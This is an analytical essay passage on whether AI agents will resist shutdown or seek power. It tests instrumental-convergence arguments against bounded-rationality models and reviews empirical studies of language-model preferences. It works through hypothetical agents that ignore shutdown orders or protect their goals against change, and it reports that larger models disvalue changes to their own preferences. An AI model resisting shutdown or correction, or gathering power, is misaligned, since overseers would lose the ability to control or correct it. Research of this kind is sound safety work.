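Some conclusions need neither extreme goals nor any assumption about which goals are common. One is Omohundro's point that an agent has a reason to stay on if it can only reach its goal while running. An engineer can conclude from this that an off switch shouldn't depend on the system's cooperation. Tarsney's absolute result also doesn't depend on how goals are distributed, because every maximizer that isn't indifferent to all outcomes prefers a position with more room in every direction. But the result fails if the agent is averse to power itself, which developers might deliberately train it to be.

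A forecast that some systems will resist shutdown, or gather more resources than their tasks need, holds only if enough of the goals that training produces extend beyond the immediate task and outweigh whatever else the system has learned, including acceptance of shutdown. These goals can be ordinary. For example, a coding assistant that cares slightly too much about finishing its program could delay a shutdown by a few minutes. How often this happens depends on $q$, and a figure of 75% from a symmetry argument is no better supported than 7.5%.

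One system would permanently disempower humanity only if it had a real chance of success and either extreme goals or at least a very lopsided trade-off between its goals and people's interests. A system with near-absolute power within reach might seek it with less extreme goals, but it would still have to value people's control over their future less than what it could gain. If many systems each took slightly more control than people intended, people might lose control without any system having extreme goals. The results of Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney don't cover that case, because each concerns a single agent.

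## Do models of agents with limited reasoning give the same conclusions?

Most of the results so far concern agents that maximize expected utility, or that miss the best option only because of noise or ignorance. Other theorists model agents that lack the time or computing power to find the best option. If they also predict that such agents will seek power and avoid shutdown, those predictions are less likely to be artefacts of assuming perfect maximization.

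### When does agreement between models count as evidence?

Levins defended robustness analysis for ecology, which had no well-tested general theory for judging how much each simplification distorts a result. If models with different false assumptions agree, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt added that the models must be at least partly independent, and that theorists who wrongly assume this independence get only "illusory robustness".

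*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) illustrates the method with a simple predator-prey model. The prey multiply at a rate $r$, the predators die at a rate $m$, and $b$ measures how well predators turn captured prey into offspring. On average there are $rb/m$ predators for each prey animal. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so the prey gain relative to the predators. If $r$ is 0.6, $m$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1, there is one predator for every five prey. If the pesticide lowers $r$ to 0.5 and raises $m$ to 0.4, there is one for every eight.

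The same model implies that both populations will rise and fall forever. That result no longer holds if the model limits how many prey the land can feed, but the pesticide result does. The pesticide result also holds if the model limits how much each predator can eat. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, add that it holds in simulations that track individual animals.

Weisberg then looks for the structure that the agreeing models share and concludes that, other things being equal, if a system has this structure, it will behave in the same way. In the pesticide example, the structure is that the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Ecologists have to study real lynxes and hares to find out whether they have that structure.

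Critics think robustness analysis proves less than it seems to. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if every model in a set is false, their agreement is no evidence that the shared result is true. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argue in *Buyer beware* (2011) that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. According to a reply, *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012), one of their reasons is that models are rarely independent in the way the method requires. In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh also poses a dilemma about replacing a worrying idealization with another assumption. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have relied on it alone. If it is another idealization, the worry remains.

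I think these objections don't refute Weisberg's conditional, because it can be true even if no real system has the shared structure. But they limit what we can conclude when models of agents agree, since their agreement can't test an assumption that all of them share.

### The best program for a given machine

A perfect maximizer in a chess tournament would have to choose the best move before its time ran out. A program that searched every line of play would eventually find it, but might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Making the agent weigh the benefit of more thinking against the time it takes doesn't solve the problem, because working out how much to think also takes time.

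Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore ask which program is best for a given machine, instead of which move is best. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ be the average score of program $l$ on that machine over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

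A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best average score at chess under tournament rules. The definition makes sense even if nobody knows which program that is.

The designer's utility function determines the score, and the program need not represent that function. If the designer counts an accepted shutdown as a success, the best program accepts shutdown. If only finished tasks count, Omohundro's argument still applies, but keeping people from using the off switch has to be worth the computing time.

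Russell and Subramanian wrote about designing efficient agents, so applying their definition to shutdown extends their work. Suppose checking for threats to its operation lowers a program's utility by 0.01 units per task, and an avoidable shutdown lowers it by 5 units. If shutdown threatens one task in 1,000, checking prevents an average loss of 0.005 units per task, so the best program doesn't check. If shutdown threatens one task in 100, checking prevents an average loss of 0.05 units, so the best program checks. A machine ten times as fast might reduce the utility lost to checking to 0.001 units per task, which would make checking worthwhile even for the rarer threat.

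The conclusion that agents avoid shutdown therefore still holds, but only when threats are common enough or computation uses few enough resources. The conclusion that they seek power holds under similar conditions, since a reserve of money or computing power that helps only in rare emergencies may not be worth the effort of acquiring it.

The change from one behaviour to another can be abrupt. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision methods that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 4 seconds, the best program uses the fastest method. On a machine twice as fast, the best method takes only 3.5 seconds, so the best program switches to it and skips the middle one. An agent that never resisted shutdown on one machine could likewise start resisting it on a faster one, even if the designer's utility function stayed the same.

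Bounded optimality also makes an agent harder to predict. Finding the best action isn't enough to forecast what the agent will do, because the best program may handle a rare situation badly to save time for common ones. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane". Their framework covers only the best program, and training may produce a worse one.

Limits on reasoning can reverse a prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, they defect in the last one because nothing comes after it. Cooperating in the round before therefore gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they always defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's result that when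 each player is a simple machine with limited memory, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. The prediction of constant defection holds only for players with enough memory.

### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues put the limit on reasoning into what the agent maximizes. Their agent begins with a default policy $p_0$, which gives the probability of each action before the agent deliberates. It then picks new probabilities $p$ to maximize

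$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. When $\beta$ is small, departures are expensive. The solution is

$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its default, and as $\beta$ grows without limit it becomes a perfect maximizer. If the default gives every option the same probability, the formula is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1/T$.

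Suppose the default gives a harmful action, such as ignoring an order to shut down, a probability of 0.001, and that the action is worth 2 units more to the agent than obeying. The odds that it takes the action are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{2\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Chance of the harmful action | Options examined on average | Value of having the harmful action available |
|---|---|---|---|
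| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 7 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 5% | 52 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 29% | 288 | 0.11 |
| 3.45 | 50% | 498 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 96% | 957 | 0.63 |

At $\beta = 1$ the agent ignores the order about 0.7% of the time, and above a $\beta$ of about 3.45 it ignores the order more often than not. If the default gave the two actions equal probability, the agent would ignore the order 88% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

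The third column comes from a search procedure that Ortega and colleagues prove gives exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option at random from its default and accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(U - U^*)}$, where $U^*$ is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. At $\beta = 1$ it accepts obedience 13.5% of the times it draws it, so it usually settles after a few draws. The default protects people because the agent rarely searches long enough to find the harmful action, which has higher utility. Generating many answers from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score is similar to raising $\beta$.

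The last column bears on power-seeking. Ortega and colleagues value a set of options by the formula

$$F = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)},$$

which approaches the utility of the best option as $\beta$ grows. Taking the value of obeying as zero, a perfect maximizer would give up nearly 2 units to keep the harmful action available. At $\beta = 1$ the agent would give up only 0.006. Agents with limited reasoning still value extra options of this kind, but perhaps too little to make sacrifices for them. Ortega and colleagues also allow a negative $\beta$, which can represent a choice that an opponent makes. In that case an additional bad option lowers the value of the set, so having more options isn't always better.

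This protection can fail when the stakes are high or the choice is repeated. Only the product of $\beta$ and the utility matters, so raising the stakes has the same effect as raising $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, an agent is more likely than not to take an action worth 7 units more than its alternative, even if the action's default probability is 0.001. Good behaviour when little is at stake is therefore weak evidence about how the agent will behave when much is at stake. Small chances also accumulate, so at $\beta = 1$ the agent in the table has about a 52% chance of ignoring at least one of 100 independent orders.

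Making the default safer raises the threshold only slowly, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the probability that the default gives the harmful action. If that probability is one in a billion, $\beta$ has to reach only about 10.4 for the agent to prefer the action. If it is exactly zero, no value of $\beta$ is high enough. Training that makes an action extremely rare therefore differs from making it impossible, and the difference grows as the agent deliberates more.

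The figures in the power-seeking theorems depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. The formula avoids this difficulty because splitting an outcome into equally good versions divides its default probability among them, so the total stays the same. But using the formula requires finding out what the default is. For a language model, the pretrained network is a natural candidate, but further training changes the model's habits as well as any goals it has.

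An observer can't recover the default from a single set of choices. Suppose an agent picks A over B 70% of the time. It may have an even default and a mild preference for A, or a 70% default toward A and no preference. If $\beta$ rises from 1 to 5, the agent with the preference will pick A about 99% of the time, while the other will still pick it 70% of the time. To predict the effect of more deliberation, a researcher has to vary the amount of deliberation and observe how the choices change.

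### Approximate maximizers in unfamiliar situations

An approximate maximizer may fail to notice small differences between options. We can model this with a threshold $\lambda$, where the agent reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than $\lambda$.

In the earlier off-button example, with four end states and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect maximizer stays on for 75% of reward functions. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, staying on is clearly better for 65% of them and shutting down is clearly better for 16%. For the other 19%, the agent could do either. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, staying on is clearly better for only 27%, and the agent could do either for 72%. So the tendencies to avoid shutdown and pursue options weaken steadily as the agent becomes less discriminating, and they are strongest when the stakes are high.

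Predictability is a bigger problem, even for an agent that maximizes exactly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent's decisions when its environment changes. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to an internal model of the world, that the observer can measure that utility, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in training. They call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

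Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. In 40% of patients, blood pressure naturally has a certain value. Treatment 0 works for half of these patients and treatment 1 works for all of them. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that holds blood pressure at that value. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond to the treatments at that blood pressure, so the system's beliefs about their responses could be almost anything.

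| The system's belief about the other 60% | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | It chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only treatment 0 works for them | 80% of all patients | 40% | Treatment 0 |
| Only treatment 1 works for them | 20% | 100% | Treatment 1 |

Both beliefs fit everything the system did in training. The observer knows only that the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8, which doesn't rule out either treatment.

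The observer can do better if the new situation resembles common ones. Suppose 80% of patients naturally had the right blood pressure, and 70% of all patients both had that blood pressure and were treated successfully under treatment 1, compared with 40% under treatment 0. Even in the worst case for the remaining 20%, treatment 1 would be ahead by 0.1, so an exact maximizer would have to choose it. Bellot and colleagues show that for an approximate maximizer, the worst-case advantage must exceed $\lambda$ before the choice is certain. If $\lambda$ were 0.15, the system could still choose either treatment.

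They also prove that if the system learns that part of its environment has changed, but the observer doesn't know how, no record of past behaviour can rule out any decision. For example, suppose an assistant obeyed every shutdown order on a company's test computers, and then learns that its new workplace enforces such orders differently. If the observer doesn't know how enforcement differs, the assistant's record doesn't show whether it will obey or resist. The theorem therefore weakens confident predictions that AI systems will avoid shutdown as much as it weakens reassurance from tests.

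The result is a worst case over all the beliefs that fit the data and doesn't imply that those beliefs are equally likely. A person's past honesty, for example, doesn't strictly rule out future theft, but it is some evidence against it. Observers can also narrow the range by watching the agent in several environments or learning how it represents the world. The range widens if the agent's goal is only a proxy for the utility they measure. In the medical example, if a patient's good result also counts as good by the system's own standard at least 90% of the time, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the two standards are related, the observer can't rule out anything.

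A theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine explains, is more encouraging. An observer who knows an agent's utility function can test the agent under many changes to its environment. If the agent's choices are always nearly the best available, the observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility, by finding the points at which the agent switches between options. For example, one treatment may cure 60% of patients, while another cures 90% of those with a hidden condition and 20% of the others. An agent that knows this switches to the second treatment when more than about 57% of patients have the condition, and the observer can infer from that switching point how the agent's estimates of the cure rates are related.

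If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem therefore meets Laymon's condition, since the result for a nearly optimal agent approaches the result for an optimal one. But applying the theorem requires far more evidence than ordinary testing provides, and an agent that does well across so many changes is already very capable.

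### An agent that acts to fulfil its predictions

Levine compares the utility maximizer with an active predictor, a model from theoretical neuroscience. The agent's goal is a probability distribution $g$ over what it will observe, which Levine describes as a prediction the agent works to make true. The surprise of an observation $x$ is $-\ln g(x)$, which is large when $g(x)$ is small. A creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

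The agent prefers policies with a low value of

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln g(x_t)\right] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world, and $I$ measures how much the agent expects the observation to tell it about that state. The first sum is expected utility in another form. If we define the utility of a course of events as the sum of $\ln g(x_t)$, minimizing expected surprise maximizes expected utility. Levine notes that any bounded utility over observations can be written this way. Without the second sum, then, the agent seeks power and avoids shutdown exactly as a maximizer with that utility function would.

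The second sum makes the active predictor value information for its own sake, whereas a maximizer seeks information only when it expects the information to improve its choices. This preference can make the active predictor avoid shutdown when a maximizer wouldn't.

Suppose an agent will learn which of four equally likely states the world is in if it stays on, and will learn nothing if it shuts down. Its goal assigns a probability of 30% to observing shutdown and 17.5% to each of the other four observations. Shutdown has a surprise of 1.20 and staying on has 1.74, so an agent that considers only surprise shuts down. The active predictor also subtracts the value of learning the state, which is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. This lowers the score for staying on to 0.36, so it stays on.

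Designers could outweigh this by giving shutdown more than half the probability in the goal. The agent would also shut down if it already knew which state the world was in, because the information would then have no value and the second sum would be zero.

The second sum is there partly to answer an objection to the simpler idea that agents just minimize surprise about their own predictions. Such an agent would go to the most predictable place it could find, such as a dark, quiet room. Being switched off would presumably suit it even better, so it wouldn't avoid shutdown. Whether a predictor resists shutdown depends on its goal distribution and on how much it values learning, and calling an AI system a predictor doesn't specify either.

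A language model is a predictor in a narrower sense. Levine explains that pretraining reduces the model's average surprise at human text, which corresponds to the half of the theory in which an agent changes its beliefs to fit the world. This doesn't imply that the model also acts to make the world fit its predictions, so applying the theory to a chatbot requires evidence that the chatbot chooses actions in this way.

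The active predictor is no easier to forecast from its behaviour than the maximizer is. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. An agent that puts on a coat may want to be warm or may expect snow.

### The assumption that all four models share

All four models allow some shutdown avoidance, and more computation usually strengthens it when staying on gives the agent higher utility. But the models are less independent than they look. The predictor's surprise term is expected utility in a different notation, so its agreement with the maximizer on that point is what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness. Ortega and colleagues' agent becomes the maximizer at one end of its range, and the approximate maximizer does so when $\lambda$ is zero.

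Every model has a fixed standard of success: the designer's utility function, the utility in the formula, or the goal distribution. The models vary how well the agent pursues that standard, so they are useful for testing the assumption of unlimited computation, but not the assumption that the agent has one stable goal. Allowing incomplete preferences relaxes part of the second assumption, and an agent with such preferences may have no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown, even if its reasoning is perfect.

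The models therefore support a conditional claim of the kind Weisberg describes. Other things being equal, an agent will tend to resist shutdown more when deliberation uses fewer resources or lasts longer, provided that its choices favour outcomes that serve a stable goal, staying on serves that goal better than shutting down, and it can consider ways of staying on. A similar claim holds for seeking power when extra options would serve the goal. Both claims depend on facts about the agent's goal and habits that none of the models specify.

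Houkes and colleagues argue that disagreements between models can also be informative, since a failure to reproduce a result can reveal an assumption that modellers had overlooked. The perfect maximizer ignores how unusual an action is, but Ortega and colleagues' agent can give this more weight than the action's value. Two systems with the same goal and computing power could therefore differ greatly in how often they resist shutdown if training gave them different defaults.

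## Do language models have preferences that a utility function can describe?

In every model of limited reasoning in the previous section, the agent had a fixed standard of success. Researchers have started to look for such a standard in language models by asking them, thousands of times, which of two outcomes they would prefer. If one utility function predicts the answers, that is some evidence for the maximizer model, because the answers might not have fit any utility function. But the predictions about shutdown and resources concern what a system does, so it also matters whether the same function predicts the system's behaviour when nobody is asking about its preferences.

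### Fitting a utility function to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed each of 23 language models, of different sizes, two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". They swapped the order of the options and usually asked each question ten times.

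A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the method has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome $o$ an average utility $\mu_o$ and a variance $\sigma_o^2$, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. At each comparison, the chooser in effect draws a utility for each outcome from that outcome's bell curve and picks the higher one. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

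$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The function $\Phi$, known as the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of zero into 50% and a large gap into nearly 100%.

Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 1. The chooser then picks the first over the second 76% of the time, the second over the third 76% of the time, and the first over the third 92% of the time. The fitting procedure starts with the observed percentages and finds the averages and variances that match them best.

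To test the fit, researchers hide some of the pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and check how often the fitted utilities predict the favoured option in the hidden pairs. This share is the held-out accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. Any behaviour is optimal for some objective, but the researchers can't adjust the utility function to fit the hidden answers because they fix it before looking at them. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which the Thurstonian model predicts from only 1,000 numbers.

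A utility function can predict a model's choices with high accuracy and still fit its preferences poorly. Accuracy counts only which option the model favours, so a fit that predicts 55% is scored as correct even when the true figure is 95%. It also depends on how hard the pairs are, since almost any ranking would put a kayak above an asteroid strike.

### Larger models gave more consistent answers

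Mazeika and colleagues found that as model size increased, held-out accuracy rose steadily and circular preferences became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. But 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, so a 1% rate would still mean about 200,000 cycles.

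The larger models also came closer to expected utility when the options were gambles. For them, the utility of a lottery such as a 50% chance of \$100 was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. This also held when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as whether a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election.

Mazeika and colleagues also ran tests related to classic predictions about AI. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value each starting situation according to the endings it made likely. This pattern broke down when the probabilities were implausible, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which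 resembles Omohundro's prediction that agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their values. Larger models also gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, although some capable models were exceptions.

They publicized some disturbing preferences too. In GPT-4o's fitted utilities, about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. To get this figure, they fitted a curve $a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country. If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is

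$$e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}.$$

When the model's answers respond only weakly to the number of lives (a small slope), a slight preference between countries produces a very large exchange rate. A ratio of ten may therefore reflect either a strong national bias or a weak response to the number of lives.

Mazeika and colleagues offered models \$1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and found that larger models came closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then slowly. They emphasize that such models put considerable weight on the future, but hyperbolic discounting also departs from the ideal agent, because it can lead a chooser to abandon its own plans. Suppose a chooser values a sum that arrives in $n$ months at $1/(1+0.25n)$ of its face value. It takes \$1,000 now over \$1,400 in two months, because the later sum is worth only \$933 to it. If both payments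 are delayed by a year, they are worth \$250 and \$311, so it chooses the \$1,400. If it always discounts from the present moment, it will switch to the \$1,000 when the year has passed.

### The same options in a different order

When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the models have to pick one. They average the answers over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as split 50–50, and they report that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out answers much better.

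The improvement doesn't settle the interpretation, because averaging recovers the model's lean under either one. Suppose a model's score favours outcome X over Y by 1 unit and the first position by 3 units, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks X 98% of the time when X comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near-indifference, although the model has a definite lean towards X that position usually overrides. But a user or a program presents the options in only one order, and in this example the order mostly decides the answer.

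In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the effect of position directly. They gave twelve models a choice between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (the usual measure of risk), and took each model's first token as its choice. None of the models reasoned before answering. For seven models, they could read the network's raw scores for each answer. For the other five, they mostly relied on repeated sampling.

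Within a single question, every possible token has a score, so the answers always have a consistent ranking. The tests therefore compare answers across questions. Among other things, they check whether a model ranks three portfolios consistently, treats two identical portfolios equally, and keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added. This last property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Aronowitz's diner, who drifts towards one noodle dish when she notices another, would violate it. A score of 1 on these tests is perfect.

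| Model | Consistent three-way rankings | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Stable odds when a worse option joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |

All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk whenever one was available. Their three-way rankings were also mostly consistent. Buchanan and Foster give the range of consistency scores as 0.957 to 1.000, but Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 in their results, or about one inconsistent triple in seven. They call the independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest property, yet eleven of the twelve models scored lower on treating identical portfolios equally. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.072 on equal treatment, which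 corresponds to choosing one of two identical portfolios about 96% of the time.

Choosing the first of two identical portfolios loses no return. The scores for the added option depend on how decisive a model is as well as how consistent it is. Gemma 4's 0.122 corresponds to odds that shift about fifteenfold, enough to turn an even split into 94–6, but a unit of expected return also moves its raw scores almost forty times as much as Llama 3.1 (8B)'s. Dividing each model's shift by this sensitivity gives a rough value for the effect of the irrelevant option, about 2 percentage points of return for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama. Gemma 4 may therefore be more consistent about value than Llama, even though it looks the least consistent in the table. Either way, the distortion rarely reverses a clear preference but can easily decide a close one.

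Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, and the highest estimate was nearly four times the lowest. For example, the estimates imply that GPT-4o tends to pick a portfolio that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% over one that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 40%, while Qwen 3 (14B) tends to pick the second.

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 afterwards. Both measurements are close to the targets, but the reported standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude the targets, contrary to their claim. The training also made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally, with scores of about 0.99. Position bias is therefore not a fixed property of the network, and developers can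 apparently train a model to choose consistently in one domain. This agrees with the earlier argument that selection makes systems consistent in the tasks that developers test.

### One noisy ranking or several

Under the Thurstonian model, every inconsistency is noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, using seven language models with public parameters. Each model compared 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 American cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people by whom a runaway car should hit. The last set comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars, so it tests the consistency of moral choices.

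If noise affects every item alike, choice probabilities must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of this condition and compared the result with simulations of noisy choosers that had one ranking. In nearly all cases, the shortfall was too large to come from a single ranking. It remained significant when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed, so the position effects don't explain it.

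In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is the most direct criticism of *Utility Engineering*, but it doesn't fully apply to the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. Their model lets noise differ between outcomes, so strong stochastic transitivity can fail even with a single ranking. Suppose X has an average utility of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while Y and Z have averages of 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. The chooser picks Y over Z almost always, but X over Z only 63% of the time. Unequal noise can't, however, make a chooser favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as GPT-OSS did with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. To defend the single ranking, someone would have to count how many of the violations are cycles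 of that kind.

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several consistent rankings and that each answer comes from one of them. The company board from the money-pump discussion works this way. If a model answered as Alice, Bob or Carol with equal probability, it would choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures with the Bradley–Terry model, which is related to Thurstone's, using up to five sets of scores and an allowance for random answers. In most cases, the mixture predicted answers on pairs not used in fitting at least as well as a single ranking did.

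The number of rankings differed widely between models. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number was 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 (31B), which consistently protected children and pregnant women, and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 (14B). On jokes, Gemma 4's number rose to about 3. Several models' answers about city populations also took more than one ranking to fit, even though those questions have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 (14B) placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the most heavily weighted one. Multiple rankings can come from confused knowledge as well as from competing values, and the fit doesn't show which is the cause. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't separate several rankings from noise that is correlated between items. They found that their method recovers up to four rankings reliably but not five, so DeepSeek-R1's 4.9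 is best read as "many" rather than as a precise count.

Predictions about an agent depend on when it switches between rankings. An agent that drew one ranking at the start of a task and kept it would pursue one goal per run, though different copies might pursue different goals, whereas one that drew a new ranking at every step could undo its own work. Chawla and colleagues asked for each comparison separately, so their data are consistent with both possibilities.

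### Models that reason before they answer

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that generate a long passage of working before the final answer, which developers call thinking, complied with the axioms consistently more often than the others.

Tak and colleagues then studied the gambling choices of one small thinking model, Qwen3-4B. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would choose a 10% chance of \$100, which is worth \$10, over a certain \$5. The model followed this rule almost exactly. Its choices switched sharply where the two options had equal expected value, it weighted outcomes close to their stated probabilities, and it gave losses little of the extra weight that people give them. But when choosing between a gamble with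 unknown odds and one with a known 50% chance, it nearly always chose the known odds, even though the two had equal expected value.

The model's preferences were unstable, which weakens this evidence for the idealization. When Tak and colleagues prompted the model to simulate mild fear, it never gambled. When they prompted it to simulate anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum. Adding a fear signal to the network's internal activations had milder effects in the same direction. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under both interventions.

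A model can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms under each prompt and still have a different utility function under each one. The theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time and doesn't require them to stay the same from one prompt to the next. Predictions that an agent will guard its goal for months assume that its preferences are stable across prompts.

### Do the preferred outcomes motivate anything?

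In all of these studies, a model chooses between written options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) instead examines whether a model works harder for an outcome it says it prefers.

Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The four domains of outcomes were saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies. For each model and domain, they hid 5% of the outcome pairs (459 to 701 pairs) and fitted utilities to the model's choices among the rest. The fitted utilities predicted the hidden choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 across the 28 fits, ranging from 0.889 to 1.000.

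Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve. Within one religion, species or country, the models almost always preferred to save more lives, so a fit that learned only this rule would get many pairs right. Average accuracy was highest for religions, at 0.986, where the number of people saved ranged from 1 to 1,000, and lowest for policies, at 0.921, which have no numbers to compare. But 0.921 is still high, and the policy rankings were specific. For instance, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked a large renewable energy investment programme near the top and a nationwide ban on abortion at the bottom.

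Next, each model wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, with one from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and could declare a tie. A little over half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie.

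They ran the same kind of contest with prompts that differed in other ways, to check that the tasks and judges could reveal a difference in effort.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of decided contests won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Ordinary prompt from the effort test | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
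| Exhortation to do its best | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Win funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but telling the model to try hard improved the work in 25 of them. The upper end of the confidence interval for the preferred outcome's advantage was 3.6 points, less than a seventh of the effect of that instruction. Telling the model to try hard also made incident reports about 66 words longer, while reports written for a preferred outcome were about 2 words longer than the others.

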